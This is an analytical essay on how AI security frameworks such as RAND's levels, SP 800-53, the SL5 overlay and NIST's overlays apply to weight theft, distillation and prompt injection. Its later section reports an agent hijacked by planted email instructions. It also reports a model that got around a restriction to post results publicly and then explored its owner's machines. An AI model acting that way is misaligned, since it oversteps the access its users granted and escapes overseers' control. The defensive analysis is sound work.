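A customer can test for substitution without the provider's help if the model's weights are public. The method from the 2024 audit compares samples of the service's answers with samples from the published weights. Using about ten samples per prompt, it had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. With a closed model, the customer can only compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones, which may show a change but not whether the model was the right one to begin with. Neither comparison can check the bill. A customer who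 cares about service integrity therefore has to negotiate it, for example through a contract that names the model version, requires notice before any change and gives an auditor access to the token records.

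## How to connect model-weight security levels to general control catalogues

A company that rents an AI model relies on the provider to protect the weights from theft. If the company asks how the weights are protected, the provider might list the SP 800-53 controls it applies, or it might claim to meet one of RAND's five security levels, which are defined by the kinds of attackers they should stop. The company can compare these answers only if someone has worked out which controls, implemented how well, would stop which attackers.

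### How RAND built the levels

The levels come from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which examines how attackers could steal, copy or imitate the weights of the most capable models. It draws mainly on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists. It grades attackers by operational capacity, from amateurs (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5), and each grade has all the abilities of those below it. It also lists 38 attack vectors, which are ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights.

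| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Exploiting software that the victim hasn't updated |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Social engineering |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | A deliberate backdoor in an authentication product |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | A prompt that makes the system run code |
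| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Picking up signals that equipment emits |
| Unauthorized physical access | 7 | Armed break-in |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Tampering with equipment the organization buys |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery |

The experts then rated how feasible each vector was for each grade of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND placed a defence against a vector in the lowest security level for whose attackers the vector scored above 1, but it adjusted the levels through further rounds of consultation and didn't follow a strict formula. Eight vectors scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company that expects only criminals and disgruntled employees can do without defences against them.

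| Level | Attackers it should stop | A measure it adds | A general standard it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | An access log for sensitive assets | First stage of a US government model for zero trust |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers | NIST's Secure Software Development Framework |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Two independent layers of security | NIST SP 800-171 or equivalent |
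| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Hardware that limits the rate of output | FedRAMP High, the strictest US baseline for government cloud services |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights | Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented information |

Each level also includes every measure from the levels below it.

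The feasibility scores assume a victim with roughly SL1 security. They show which attacks a company needs to defend against, but the claim that the SL4 measures would hold off an OC4 attacker rests on expert judgement. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but differed widely on the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder OC5. RAND describes its benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a provider that announces "we are at SL4" is reporting its own assessment, and a customer should ask who tested it.

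### What has followed since 2024

The term "SL5" has broadened. RAND's levels cover theft but not tampering or interruptions of service. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme that would also protect AI systems from malicious modification and sabotage. The SL5 Task Force, a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, is writing a technical standard for the level. The Task Force says in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practices at AI companies don't reach SL5, as RAND also concluded in 2024.

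RAND has also applied its method to a second asset, the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 attack vectors against this asset and defines five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5). It renames the 2024 levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5 and uses "SL" for both scales. An organization might reasonably choose WSL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its techniques, so a crosswalk that cites "SL4" should also name the asset and the source document.

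### Why a shared topic doesn't establish a level

A security level is a claim that an attacker of a stated capacity will probably fail. That depends on many measures together, so no single crosswalk row can establish it. RAND warns that extra spending on one category of attack doesn't make up for a gap in another. If an engineer has left a poorly protected copy of the weights on a test server, locks on the main datacenter won't protect that copy. A company that blocked 37 of the 38 attack vectors could report 97% coverage and still lose its weights through the remaining one.

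For the same reason, average coverage can't be converted into a security level. Open Security Architecture estimates that SP 800-53 covers the 243 controls in an earlier version of the AI Controls Matrix by 74.4% on average, with 37 fully covered and two only weakly covered. That average may help a team plan its paperwork, but it doesn't show the weakest point on the way to the weights, which is what an attacker will look for.

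RAND's tables list FedRAMP High as one of 41 measures that SL4 adds, so a row linking the two would be correct but easy to misread. The other 40 include confidential computing (hardware that protects data during processing) and four independent layers of security. FedRAMP High overlaps with some of them, but RAND would hardly have listed them if it had considered FedRAMP High enough. A customer who saw only the row might take a cloud provider's FedRAMP authorization as proof of SL4.

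A published guideline becomes weaker in a similar way. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) calls RAND's recommendations relatively comprehensive, but its general guideline for protecting weights recommends NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, "an approximate equivalent" such as SP 800-172, or the high-impact baseline of SP 800-53. For other equivalents, it refers readers to crosswalks, including one between SP 800-53 and ISO/IEC 27001.

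These documents cover overlapping topics but differ in the level of protection they call for. SP 800-172 sets enhanced requirements for defending against advanced attackers, while the Cybersecurity Framework lets each organization set its own target. RAND observes that organizations using flexible frameworks can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what robust security requires. Two developers could both follow the profile's advice and still differ greatly in how capable an attacker they could stop.

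The word "high" adds to the confusion because the impact levels in NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* measure how much harm a breach would do, while RAND's levels are based on who might cause it. The high-impact baseline therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed level on RAND's scale, even though an organization with high-impact systems may well attract capable attackers.

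### How one control can have very different strengths

Limits on outbound data show how much a row can leave out. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. (RAND puts frontier models in the terabytes.) An intruder who can use the whole permitted rate needs a time of

*t* = *S* / *r*

to copy them, where *S* is the size of the weights and *r* is the limit. At one gigabyte per second, a full copy takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. At one gigabyte per day, it takes 1,000 days. Both systems would satisfy a row reading "outbound transfer is limited", although one limit is 86,400 times tighter than the other.

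Even 1,000 days may not be enough, because RAND notes that most advanced, persistent intruders stay for years before anyone discovers them. To prevent intruders from taking a full copy for five years, the company would have to limit data transfer to about half a gigabyte per day. It might decide that a model that old is no longer worth protecting, but a crosswalk has no place to record that risk decision.

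The calculation also depends on assumptions that the company has to check. If the thief can compress the weights to a quarter of their size without ruining the model, the theft takes 250 days instead of 1,000. If the company keeps copies at ten sites, each with its own limit of one gigabyte per day, an intruder with access to all ten could copy a different tenth of the weights from each and finish in 100 days. The limit should therefore apply to all exits combined.

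RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits: some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. They may have disagreed partly because they had different uses of the model in mind. A 500-word answer takes up about three kilobytes, so a limit of one gigabyte per day allows roughly 330,000 answers. That is plenty for a research team of a few hundred people but far too little for a popular public chatbot.

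A data-transfer limit that protects weights does almost nothing to protect smaller secrets. An employee could describe a new training method in a few kilobytes, which would pass through the tightest of these limits in under a second. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that algorithmic insights can also leak through a conversation or a visible screen.

### What the SL5 Standard adds to SP 800-53

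Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, try to write the missing strength into the controls themselves. The document is the SL5 Task Force's preliminary draft 0.1, dated March 2026, and is an overlay on SP 800-53. It contains 43 controls in ten of the catalogue's families. One of these controls, on supplier inventories, comes from a separate NIST publication on supply chains (SP 800-161). For each control, they reprint NIST's text unchanged and add guidance, parameter values or both. A parameter is a blank that NIST leaves for the organization to fill in, such as how often to run a test.

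The overlay assumes a network with no outside connections. This network contains Weight Enclaves, which are even more isolated areas for systems that work directly with the weights. The table shows six of the additions. A number in parentheses marks an enhancement, which extends a basic control.

| Control | What SP 800-53 leaves to the organization | What the SL5 Standard specifies |
|---|---|---|
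| PE-3(8) Access Control Vestibules | Where to install double-door entrances | Every entry and exit of the secure rooms |
| CM-7(5) Authorized Software | Which programs may run | In the enclaves, only tested and signed code, with no interactive coding |
| AC-4(15) Detection of Unsanctioned Information | What to block | Poisoned data, jailbreak attempts and other hostile content |
| SC-8(5) Protected Distribution System | Which physical protection to give cables | Hardened or alarmed lines for all enclave traffic leaving the secure rooms, even if encrypted |
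| SC-29 Heterogeneity | Where to use diverse products | At least two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link between sites |
| SC-49 Hardware-Enforced Separation | Which parts of a system to separate | AI chips from their host computers, with the chip in control |

SC-49 would be easy to mark as met too early. The memory isolation in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a protected area of the host's processor, according to Thiergart and colleagues, and commercial designs don't defend against physical attacks. If the row's test were whether the chips "support memory isolation", hardware that falls short of the SL5 text would pass.

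Adapting a government standard for private companies sometimes weakens it. For physical security, the draft borrows from ICD 705, the US rules for rooms that hold intelligence material. A government official normally accredits such a room, but the draft lets the company's own chief security officer or site manager do so. It also replaces government clearances with the Task Force's private vetting tiers, SenL-1 to SenL-5. Thiergart and colleagues describe private vetting as inherently limited and ask whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance at all. Two buildings with identical walls, alarms and shielding could still offer different protection, because a foreign agency might find it easier to place someone in one of them.

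### What the first revision leaves out

A company that implemented all 43 controls would not have reached SL5, because the draft covers only measures that a company has to plan years ahead, such as buildings and chips. It leaves most of the controls in existing high-security baselines to later revisions, which are meant to map SL5 to Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems with classified data.

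Several of the 43 controls also lack detail. For ten of them, the guidance mainly tells organizations to apply SP 800-161. The draft sets parameter values for only 19, and exfiltration prevention, SC-7(10), is not one of them. Its guidance requires hardware that caps outbound data from the enclaves at a rate that makes theft "infeasible within acceptable time scales". But it gives no rate, time or test frequency, and an appendix lists the bandwidth threshold as an open question. A limit of one gigabyte per second would clearly be too high, but an assessor would have no number in the draft to cite against it. The draft also gives an assessor and a company no way to settle whether ten gigabytes per day, which allows a copy in 100 days, is low enough.

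The draft reasonably leaves the limit open, because a suitable number depends on the size of the model and how much output its users need. But it could have required each company to record the size of the weights, the minimum number of days a theft should take and the resulting rate. The guidance notes that the method works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave. If it isn't, the guidance calls for other controls. It also requires physical media for larger transfers between enclaves, so the company has to guard that route separately.

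Thiergart and colleagues want to protect the integrity and availability of models as well as prevent theft. They also consider AI models that sabotage research or copy themselves out of the network, which they treat as a kind of insider threat. They argue that defences against states overlap with those needed against such models, but the first revision of their draft leaves measures specific to misaligned AI to later versions.

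The choice of threat model affects even the construction of the building, because the parts of ICD 705 that apply depend on whether a company is mainly worried about theft of weights and keys, or also about sabotage, "autonomy threats" and theft of research methods. The draft doesn't set out which parts go with which choice. Two companies could choose different threats and both report that they meet the applicable requirements, so a mapping to this section needs to state which threats were chosen. The choice also changes which measures count as defences. For example, a bandwidth limit doesn't stop a model from quietly corrupting the results of safety experiments, because the model doesn't need to send anything past the limit to do so.

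### Following one requirement from the catalogue to the overlay

Dual authorization, AC-3(2), controls who can carry out operations on the weights. The table shows how it appears in the catalogue, RAND's levels and the overlay.

| Document | Requirement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53 | Two authorized people approve the commands that the organization has chosen | Which commands need approval |
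| RAND's SL3 | Protocols for sensitive interactions with weights, for example approval by several people | How many people, and how carefully the company vets them |
| SL5 Standard | Two people approve, and for weight operations at least one is a custodian at the highest vetting tier | The exact list of operations |

A company could meet the SP 800-53 control as written by requiring two approvals to delete audit logs, even if it let a single engineer export the weights. The overlay makes that approach much harder to defend, because it directs companies to emphasize operations on protected models and the keys that unlock them. It also calls for technical enforcement, such as splitting a secret so that neither person can act alone.

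But the overlay only gives companies guidance on what to emphasize when they fill in the blank in NIST's AC-3(2). Filling it in for them with "every command that decrypts, copies or exports protected weights" would have given assessors something to test. A crosswalk from AC-3(2) to SL5 would look the same with or without the overlay, unless the mapper cited the overlay's text as well as the control number.

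### The state of NIST's own AI overlays

NIST's AI overlays began as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, or COSAiS. On 20 October 2026 it renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS), citing the executive order of 29 September. The new name appears on the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, but documents issued earlier keep the old one. The project has five proposed use cases:

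- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on an LLM
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single AI agent
- using several agents together
- security controls for AI developers

So far the project page lists a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline from January 2026, but no public draft of any overlay. NIST first hoped to issue a draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In the outline, NIST (2026) moved the target for the first drafts to the third fiscal quarter, April to June 2026, and planned to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. Using the overlays will be voluntary.

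The outline covers only predictive AI, with two scenarios: forecasting equipment failures and screening job applicants. A developer protecting frontier weights will probably find the overlay for developers more useful, and the company with the customer-service assistant needs the one for generative AI. Neither overlay has detailed text to map to yet.

NIST assumes in the outline that the organization has already implemented the moderate-impact baseline of SP 800-53, though it has asked reviewers for alternatives and intends to revisit the assumption. The complete SL5 overlay, by contrast, is meant to build on Impact Level 6, a much more demanding baseline. Two overlays may therefore tailor the same control and still describe very different systems, since most of the protection comes from the baseline controls.

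To choose controls, NIST maps attacks from its own taxonomy to SP 800-53, checks which controls the moderate baseline already contains and tailors the result. The outline gives 11 sample controls, five of them in the baseline, and proposes 48 more. Each sample lists the relevant attacks, assumptions and AI life cycle stages, all of which most crosswalks omit. But none changes the requirement itself. Ten change only the discussion. The other, on vulnerability scanning, also sets a parameter value for when to scan (at deployment, after significant changes and "at organization-defined intervals"), but organizations must still choose the intervals.

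SC-7(10) appears in both overlays but guards against different attacks in each. In the SL5 Standard, it is meant to prevent bulk theft of the weights. In NIST's outline, it is mostly meant to stop attackers from using the deployed model to extract information about the model and its training data. NIST applies it to deployment and maintenance but not to training, where it expects ordinary IT methods to suffice. The SL5 Standard places training inside the enclaves and therefore behind the bandwidth limit. Both choices make sense for their intended users, but a tool that joined the two overlays by identifier would miss these differences and report a perfect match.

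### Does an overlay avoid the faults of a crosswalk?

Overlays are useful because they put the extra requirement next to the control, where an assessor will read it. With a crosswalk from SP 800-53 to SL5, the assessor would have to consult another document to work out what is missing. Once the overlay fills in a blank left in a control, two assessors should reach the same answer, because they can check specifics such as whether every entrance has double doors or whether a link has encryption devices from two suppliers. Thiergart and colleagues chose the format partly because it highlights what differs from existing baselines. An organization that already uses SP 800-53 can add those differences to its plan without learning a new catalogue.

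NIST allows overlays to modify control text, but neither of these overlays does. Most of their additions are guidance, and it is unclear whether companies must follow it. For example, the SL5 Standard uses words such as "must" and "prohibited" in text that it labels supplemental. An assessor who tests only the numbered requirement might ignore that text, while another might fail a company for departing from it.

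An overlay is also limited to what its catalogue covers. The rules for building secure rooms had no direct equivalent in SP 800-53, so Thiergart and colleagues put them in a section outside the overlay. A team that imported only the 43 controls into its compliance software would miss those rules. NIST has asked reviewers to suggest controls that SP 800-53 lacks, which gives it more room to go beyond the catalogue.

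The larger difficulty is that stronger individual controls don't necessarily make the whole system secure. Thiergart and colleagues can specify each lock, cable and approval, but whether the system would stop a state intelligence service depends on how the parts work together and on attack routes that nobody anticipated. RAND's SL5 requires eight independent layers of security. Independence is a property of the whole system, so a team can check it only by attacking the system or by analysing which failures would bring down several layers at once.

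On balance, an overlay is the better tool for an organization that already works with SP 800-53, provided it sets the required strength in parameters or requirements. Companies that start from ISO/IEC 42001 or OWASP's lists will still need a crosswalk to use it. That crosswalk can lose the required strength, because linking an ISO control to SC-7(10) by number links it to NIST's general text, which doesn't include the overlay's bandwidth limit.

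A mapper can prevent this by recording the strength in the row. The entry below does so for the transfer limit, with illustrative figures.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Control and version | SC-7(10), as tailored in SL5 Standard 0.1 |
| Value | Half a gigabyte per day, for all network exits together |
| Assumption | The weights take up at least one terabyte after compression |
| Attacker | An OC5 intruder who controls the software and stays hidden for five years |
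| Test | Automated and manual attempts to export weights, as in RAND's SL4 |
| Routes not covered | Physical media, imitation of the model from its answers, and smaller secrets |

The entry takes longer to write than a bare link, and its owner has to revise it whenever the model changes size. If the next model compresses to 200 gigabytes, the same limit would allow a full copy in 400 days.

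## A worked test: abuse of access that was validly granted

Authorized-access abuse is harm done through the valid access of an employee, a customer or an AI agent. For example, an employee who has permission to read a model's weights might try to copy them. Most access controls wouldn't slow that employee, because they check for permission and the employee has it. A limit on outbound data slows anyone who tries to copy the weights, including people with permission to read them.

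Abuse of validly granted access differs from ordinary intrusion because the harm would still happen if every access check worked as designed. A perfect check would recognize an impostor using a stolen password, but it would still admit an employee who misuses their own access.

### Four cases

1. An employee copies the weights. A model provider lets an engineer read the weights in order to test them, and the engineer takes a copy to a competitor.
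2. A customer copies the model through its answers. The customer pays for the provider's API (the interface through which software sends requests to the model) and trains a rival model on the replies, which the terms of service forbid.
3. An outsider redirects an agent. An instruction planted in an email leads the customer-service assistant to use its refund permission on an order that nobody placed.
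4. An agent strays from its task. A user lends an agent credentials so that it can repair one program, and the agent uses them to look around the user's other machines. No outsider is involved.

OWASP's excessive agency overlaps with the third and fourth cases, but it describes a condition of the system rather than an event. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* describes the 2026 entry as a model holding more permission, autonomy or functionality than its task requires. The assistant needs permission to issue refunds, so a company could remove every unnecessary permission and still pay the false refund. If nobody checks refunds before the money is sent, the assistant has too much autonomy.

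### Why a row about access misses the abuse

An access control decides one request at a time. It takes a user *u*, an object *o* and an action *a*, and returns

allow(*u*, *o*, *a*) = yes or no.

When someone abuses validly granted access, each access check correctly approves the request. The harm depends on the purpose, number, or order of the requests, which are not inputs to the check.

Suppose a provider allows each account 1,000 requests a day, and someone who controls 1,000 accounts sends 500 a day from each. That makes 1,000 × 500 × 30 = 15 million requests a month, but a report of accounts over their limit would list none of them, because each stays at half its limit.

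If two frameworks require checking only whether the user is authorized, a crosswalk would show them as a perfect match, even though neither would address the 15 million requests.

*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) shows how a crosswalk can miss this abuse. The paper links OWASP's 2025 LLM list to older kinds of web attack and to CWE, MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses. It maps excessive agency to "Unauthorized Action and Privilege Escalation", citing CWE-862 (missing authorization) and CWE-306 (missing authentication). An agent that passes both checks and then misuses its permission has neither weakness. CWE-250, which covers running with unnecessary privileges, would have been closer.

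The same table maps unbounded consumption to resource exhaustion. OWASP's entry for unbounded consumption includes copying a model by collecting its answers, but a customer who does this pays for the queries and doesn't exhaust the servers. Looking for the nearest web weakness was reasonable for Singh and colleagues, who were studying how language models change known web attacks. But a company that used their table to choose controls would check who can act and whether the service stays up, and would miss two of the four cases.

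Sorting attackers by the access they hold has a similar limit. One of the six adversary classes in the review by Zhou and colleagues is the "query-only user", who sends text to the model and reads the replies, as every paying customer can. The class helps a provider work out what such an attacker could reach, but it doesn't help identify which customer is the attacker.

### What developers report about copying through APIs

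Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, defines distillation as prompting a model for outputs that can serve as training data for a different model. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, so neither the technique nor a typical prompt is suspicious by itself.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of extracting the abilities of its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges. It includes an example of the kind of prompt they used, a request for careful data analysis that any business might send. Anthropic says it recognized the campaigns because variations on such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow ability.

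Later reports describe larger campaigns. Kundu's *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* reports that Anthropic told two US senators in June that accounts run by Alibaba's AI team had held 28.8 million conversations with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Anthropic has now identified campaigns by seven laboratories, and that it accuses Moonshot of forwarding its own customers' requests to Claude and presenting the replies as those of its Kimi model.

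The averages in the last column are calculated from the reported totals.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, as Anthropic reported in February 2026 | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 in all |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June 2026, as Kundu reports | 28.8 million | About 25,000 | 26 a day |
| Moonshot's forwarded requests, ten days, as The Next Web reports | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | Under 6 a day |
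| The illustration above, 30 days | 15 million | 1,000 | 500 a day |

The real accounts sent far fewer requests than those in the illustration, at least on average, though a few accounts may have sent much of the traffic. An employee who uses Claude for work could easily send 26 requests a day. The forwarded requests would have been even harder to recognize, because real customers had presumably written them for ordinary reasons.

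A lower limit on each account can't solve this. To hold *N* accounts to a total of *V* requests over *T* days, the limit has to be

*L* = *V* / (*N* × *T*).

For 25,000 accounts, 45 days and a total of one million requests, *L* is 0.89, so each account could send less than one request a day. No provider could sell access that restricted, so the limit has to apply to the group, and the provider first has to find out which accounts belong together.

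A pure case of authorized-access abuse is a customer who signs up under its own name and later breaks the terms. These campaigns differ because Anthropic calls the accounts fraudulent and doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, so a perfect identity check would have refused them. Still, many controls that a crosswalk would cite, such as encryption and database permissions, could have worked throughout and passed an audit. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, OpenAI reports that the operators manipulated the model's responses to obtain reasoning it normally withholds, without breaking its encryption, compromising a database or gaining direct access to stored conversations.

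The figures come from the companies that made the accusations, which have commercial and political reasons to make them. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who attributes the allegations to anxiety about losing technological dominance and notes that distillation is common across the industry. Alibaba had not replied to their request for comment. Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns with high confidence from technical records and, in some cases, corroboration from industry partners. Besides Anthropic and OpenAI, Google has described a campaign of over 100,000 prompts against its Gemini model, according to Computer Weekly. The evidence that large-scale copying occurs is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular total or culprit.

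LawAI, a legal research institute, objects to calling distillation "theft". The word also affects the mapping. A mapper who files the second case under "model theft" will probably look for controls on stored weights, such as encryption and locked server rooms, but a customer who copies the model through its answers never touches those weights.

### What developers report about agents

An example of the third case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers disclosed in June 2025. OWASP (2025) cites it under Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) in the announcement of its agentic list. Someone with no access of their own could use hidden instructions to make the assistant pass on information that it had permission to read.

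Zhou and colleagues explain that this is hard to prevent inside the model because a developer's instructions, a user's question and a retrieved document reach it as one sequence of tokens, and current models have no point where a rule could keep them separate. A company can mark an email as text to read, as the chatbot sandbox experiment did, but the model may still follow instructions in it.

The company's remaining option is to limit what a deceived agent can do. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity gives the same advice in the announcement of OWASP's 2026 LLM list (OWASP, 2026). He adds that expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly on excessive agency. Zenity's business is securing agents, so he has an interest in the ranking, but the advice follows from Zhou and colleagues' point even if the ranking is wrong.

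The clearest first-hand account of the fourth case is OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026). OpenAI was testing a model built to work alone for long periods. Staff told it to post its benchmark results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The model instead followed the benchmark's own instructions to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. To do so, it got around a restriction meant to block outside access.

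This incident is also mixed. The model exceeded its instructions, which fits the fourth case, but it also defeated a technical barrier, and a perfect barrier would have stopped it. A second incident in the same account fits the fourth case better. When a resource the model had been using disappeared, it began to explore and log in to its owner's other machines without a good reason. It also tried to access other employees' machines, but failed. Those attempts were at least as bad as exploring the owner's machines, but the model could get into only the owner's because it was working with the owner's access.

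OpenAI paused access and rebuilt its safeguards around whole sessions. The old controls checked whether each action was allowed. The new monitor also assesses what a series of actions is leading to, and it can pause the model and alert the user.

No first-hand report of an employee copying a frontier model's weights appears to be public. The best available basis for the first case is RAND's interviews with security experts about what insiders could do.

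### Grading eight frameworks

The grades below separate a document that mentions a subject from one that asks for something to be done about it.

- Absent: no item names this abuse. A general duty to assess risks or manage accounts doesn't count.
- Topic named: an item names the abuse or a subject that plainly includes it, but asks for nothing specific against it.
- Specific requirement: an item asks for or recommends an action against this abuse in particular.
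- Requirement with a test: the document asks for a protective measure and also asks someone to try the abuse and see whether the measure holds.

A recommendation in a voluntary framework counts as a requirement. Where the grade is "absent", the table gives the nearest item. RAND doesn't number its measures, so the RAND cells name the level or the attack.

| Framework | 1. Employee copies weights | 2. Customer copies through answers | 3. Outsider redirects agent | 4. Agent strays from task |
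|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | Absent (A.3.2, roles) | Topic named (B.6.2.6) | Absent (Clause 6.1) | Topic named (A.9.4) |
| AI RMF 1.0 with AI 600-1 | Topic named (AI 600-1, 2.9) | Specific requirement (MS-2.7-007) | Specific requirement (MS-2.7-007) | Topic named (Manage 2.4) |
| OWASP LLM list 2026 | Absent (LLM02) | Specific requirement (LLM06) | Requirement with a test (LLM01) | Specific requirement (LLM03) |
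| OWASP agentic list | Absent (ASI03) | Absent (ASI02) | Specific requirement (ASI01) | Specific requirement (ASI03) |
| MITRE ATLAS | Topic named (AML.T0025) | Specific requirement (AML.T0024.002, AML.M0004) | Specific requirement (AML.T0051.001, AML.M0020) | Absent (AML.T0053) |
| AI Controls Matrix 1.1 | Topic named (model theft category) | Topic named (model theft category, MDS-06) | Specific requirement (AIS-15) | At least topic named (IAM-05) |
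| RAND's levels | Requirement with a test (approvals at SL3, export tests at SL4) | Topic named (distillation, an attack vector) | Absent (prompts that run code, an attack vector) | Absent (SL3, insiders) |
| SL5 Standard 0.1 | Requirement with a test (AC-3(2), SC-7(10)) | Absent (SC-7(10)) | Specific requirement (AC-4(15)) | Topic named (threat model) |

A bare crosswalk would fill 23 of the 32 cells (72%). Thirteen cells (41%) have at least a specific requirement, and only three (9%) include a test.

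The grades are judgements, and several cells could reasonably go up or down.

The two top grades in the first column go to RAND's benchmarks, which nobody certifies, and the SL5 draft, which still sets no transfer rate for judging the tests in SC-7(10).

NIST's grade in that column depends on which copy of the risk list a mapper uses. In AI 600-1, the entry on information security covers both AI that helps attackers and attacks on AI systems that could compromise the confidentiality of model weights. Kressel and colleagues reproduce the twelve risks in SAFE-AI, but their version of this entry keeps only the part about helping attackers. Someone who mapped from their copy would find no mention of weights and grade the cell as absent.

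The second column looks better than it is. All three of its specific requirements could drop to "topic named":

- OWASP's 2025 entry on unbounded consumption recommends limiting requests from "a single source entity". The grade assumes that the 2026 entry keeps this advice.
- The ATLAS mitigation AML.M0004 limits the number and rate of queries that a user can make.
- The action in AI 600-1 asks organizations to test resistance to model extraction by attacking the system, but doesn't propose a defence to test.

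The first two are the kind of limit that 25,000 lightly used accounts can stay within. A red team (people who attack a system to test it) would probably use only a handful of accounts, so it would miss the problem too. A stricter mapper would therefore find no specific requirement against the second case in any of the eight frameworks, and the overall figure would fall from 13 cells to ten (31%).

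ISO's cell in that column is based on guidance for operating and monitoring AI systems, which gives model stealing as an example of an AI-specific security threat. Model stealing usually means copying a model through queries, so it counts for the second case and not the first. A company that also follows ISO 27001 could cite that standard's data leakage control (A.8.12) for the employee, but the row is graded on ISO/IEC 42001 alone.

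OWASP's top grade in the third column again relies on the 2025 text, which recommends limited privileges, human approval for risky actions, and simulated attacks. If the 2026 entry no longer mentions simulated attacks, the grade falls by one. The agentic list's grade could go up because the project behind OWASP's industry crosswalk publishes test cases for agents, but those test cases belong to the crosswalk, not the list. The AI Controls Matrix includes auditing guidelines, but they don't raise its grade, because an audit can confirm that a defence exists without attacking it. The SL5 control blocks hostile content at the border of an isolated network, so it would be of little use to a company whose assistant reads customer emails.

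The fourth column has the most disputable cells. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarizes ASI03 as agents unintentionally reusing, escalating or leaking inherited credentials or access. Reuse of inherited credentials fits the fourth case, but OWASP's own announcement gives an example of leaked credentials, which is closer to ordinary intrusion. Someone who relied on that example alone would give a lower grade.

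ISO's A.9.4 requires an organization to ensure that an AI system is used as intended. It reads most naturally as a rule for the people who use the system, and a reader who takes it that way would grade the cell as absent. Manage 2.4 in the AI RMF calls for ways to shut down systems whose results are inconsistent with intended use, but someone has to notice the inconsistency first. The grade for the matrix is a minimum because least privilege (IAM-05) comes from the older cloud catalogue and applies to accounts in general. Any control in the matrix that specifically limits what agents may do would raise that grade.

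ATLAS has no item for the fourth case because it catalogues what attackers do, and this case has no attacker. Kressel and colleagues note that accidental threats can have similar consequences to attacks and should be included in any threat-informed defence. But their table starts from attacks, so an organization would have to add a row for an agent that strays from its task.

### Whether the older controls would be enough

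Experienced security staff may object that little of this is new. Least privilege (giving people only the access their work needs), separation of duties, logging and insider-threat programmes are decades old, and SP 800-53 covers them in AC-6, AC-5, the audit family and PM-12 respectively. It also has a control for monitoring valid accounts for unusual behaviour, AC-2(12). Open Security Architecture links an earlier version of the AI Controls Matrix to 11 access controls, ten audit controls and six personnel controls. If a crosswalk sends the reader to account management when a better control is a few rows away, the fault is in the mapping rather than the catalogue.

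For the employee, this is largely right. Least privilege would let most engineers send the model questions without opening its files. Dual authorization would require a second person to approve any export. Monitoring could flag an engineer who suddenly reads every file, and an insider-threat programme could connect that with other warning signs. A row that linked theft by employees to these controls, and specified which operations need approval, would cover most of the first case. It would still need numbers that set the strength of the controls, such as how fast data may leave. Two employees working together could also defeat dual authorization, a weakness that is not specific to AI.

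The objection fails when the customer is the one abusing access. Least privilege can't remove the customer's access to the model's answers, because those answers are the product. Separation of duties and insider-threat programmes apply to the provider's own staff. Each account's log looks normal. The closest older control in SP 800-53 is probably AC-23, which covers protection against data mining. In its discussion of the control, NIST suggests limiting the number and frequency of database queries and alerting staff to unusual ones. A mapper could easily extend this from databases to models, but it would still lack the most important step, which is adding up requests across accounts under common control.

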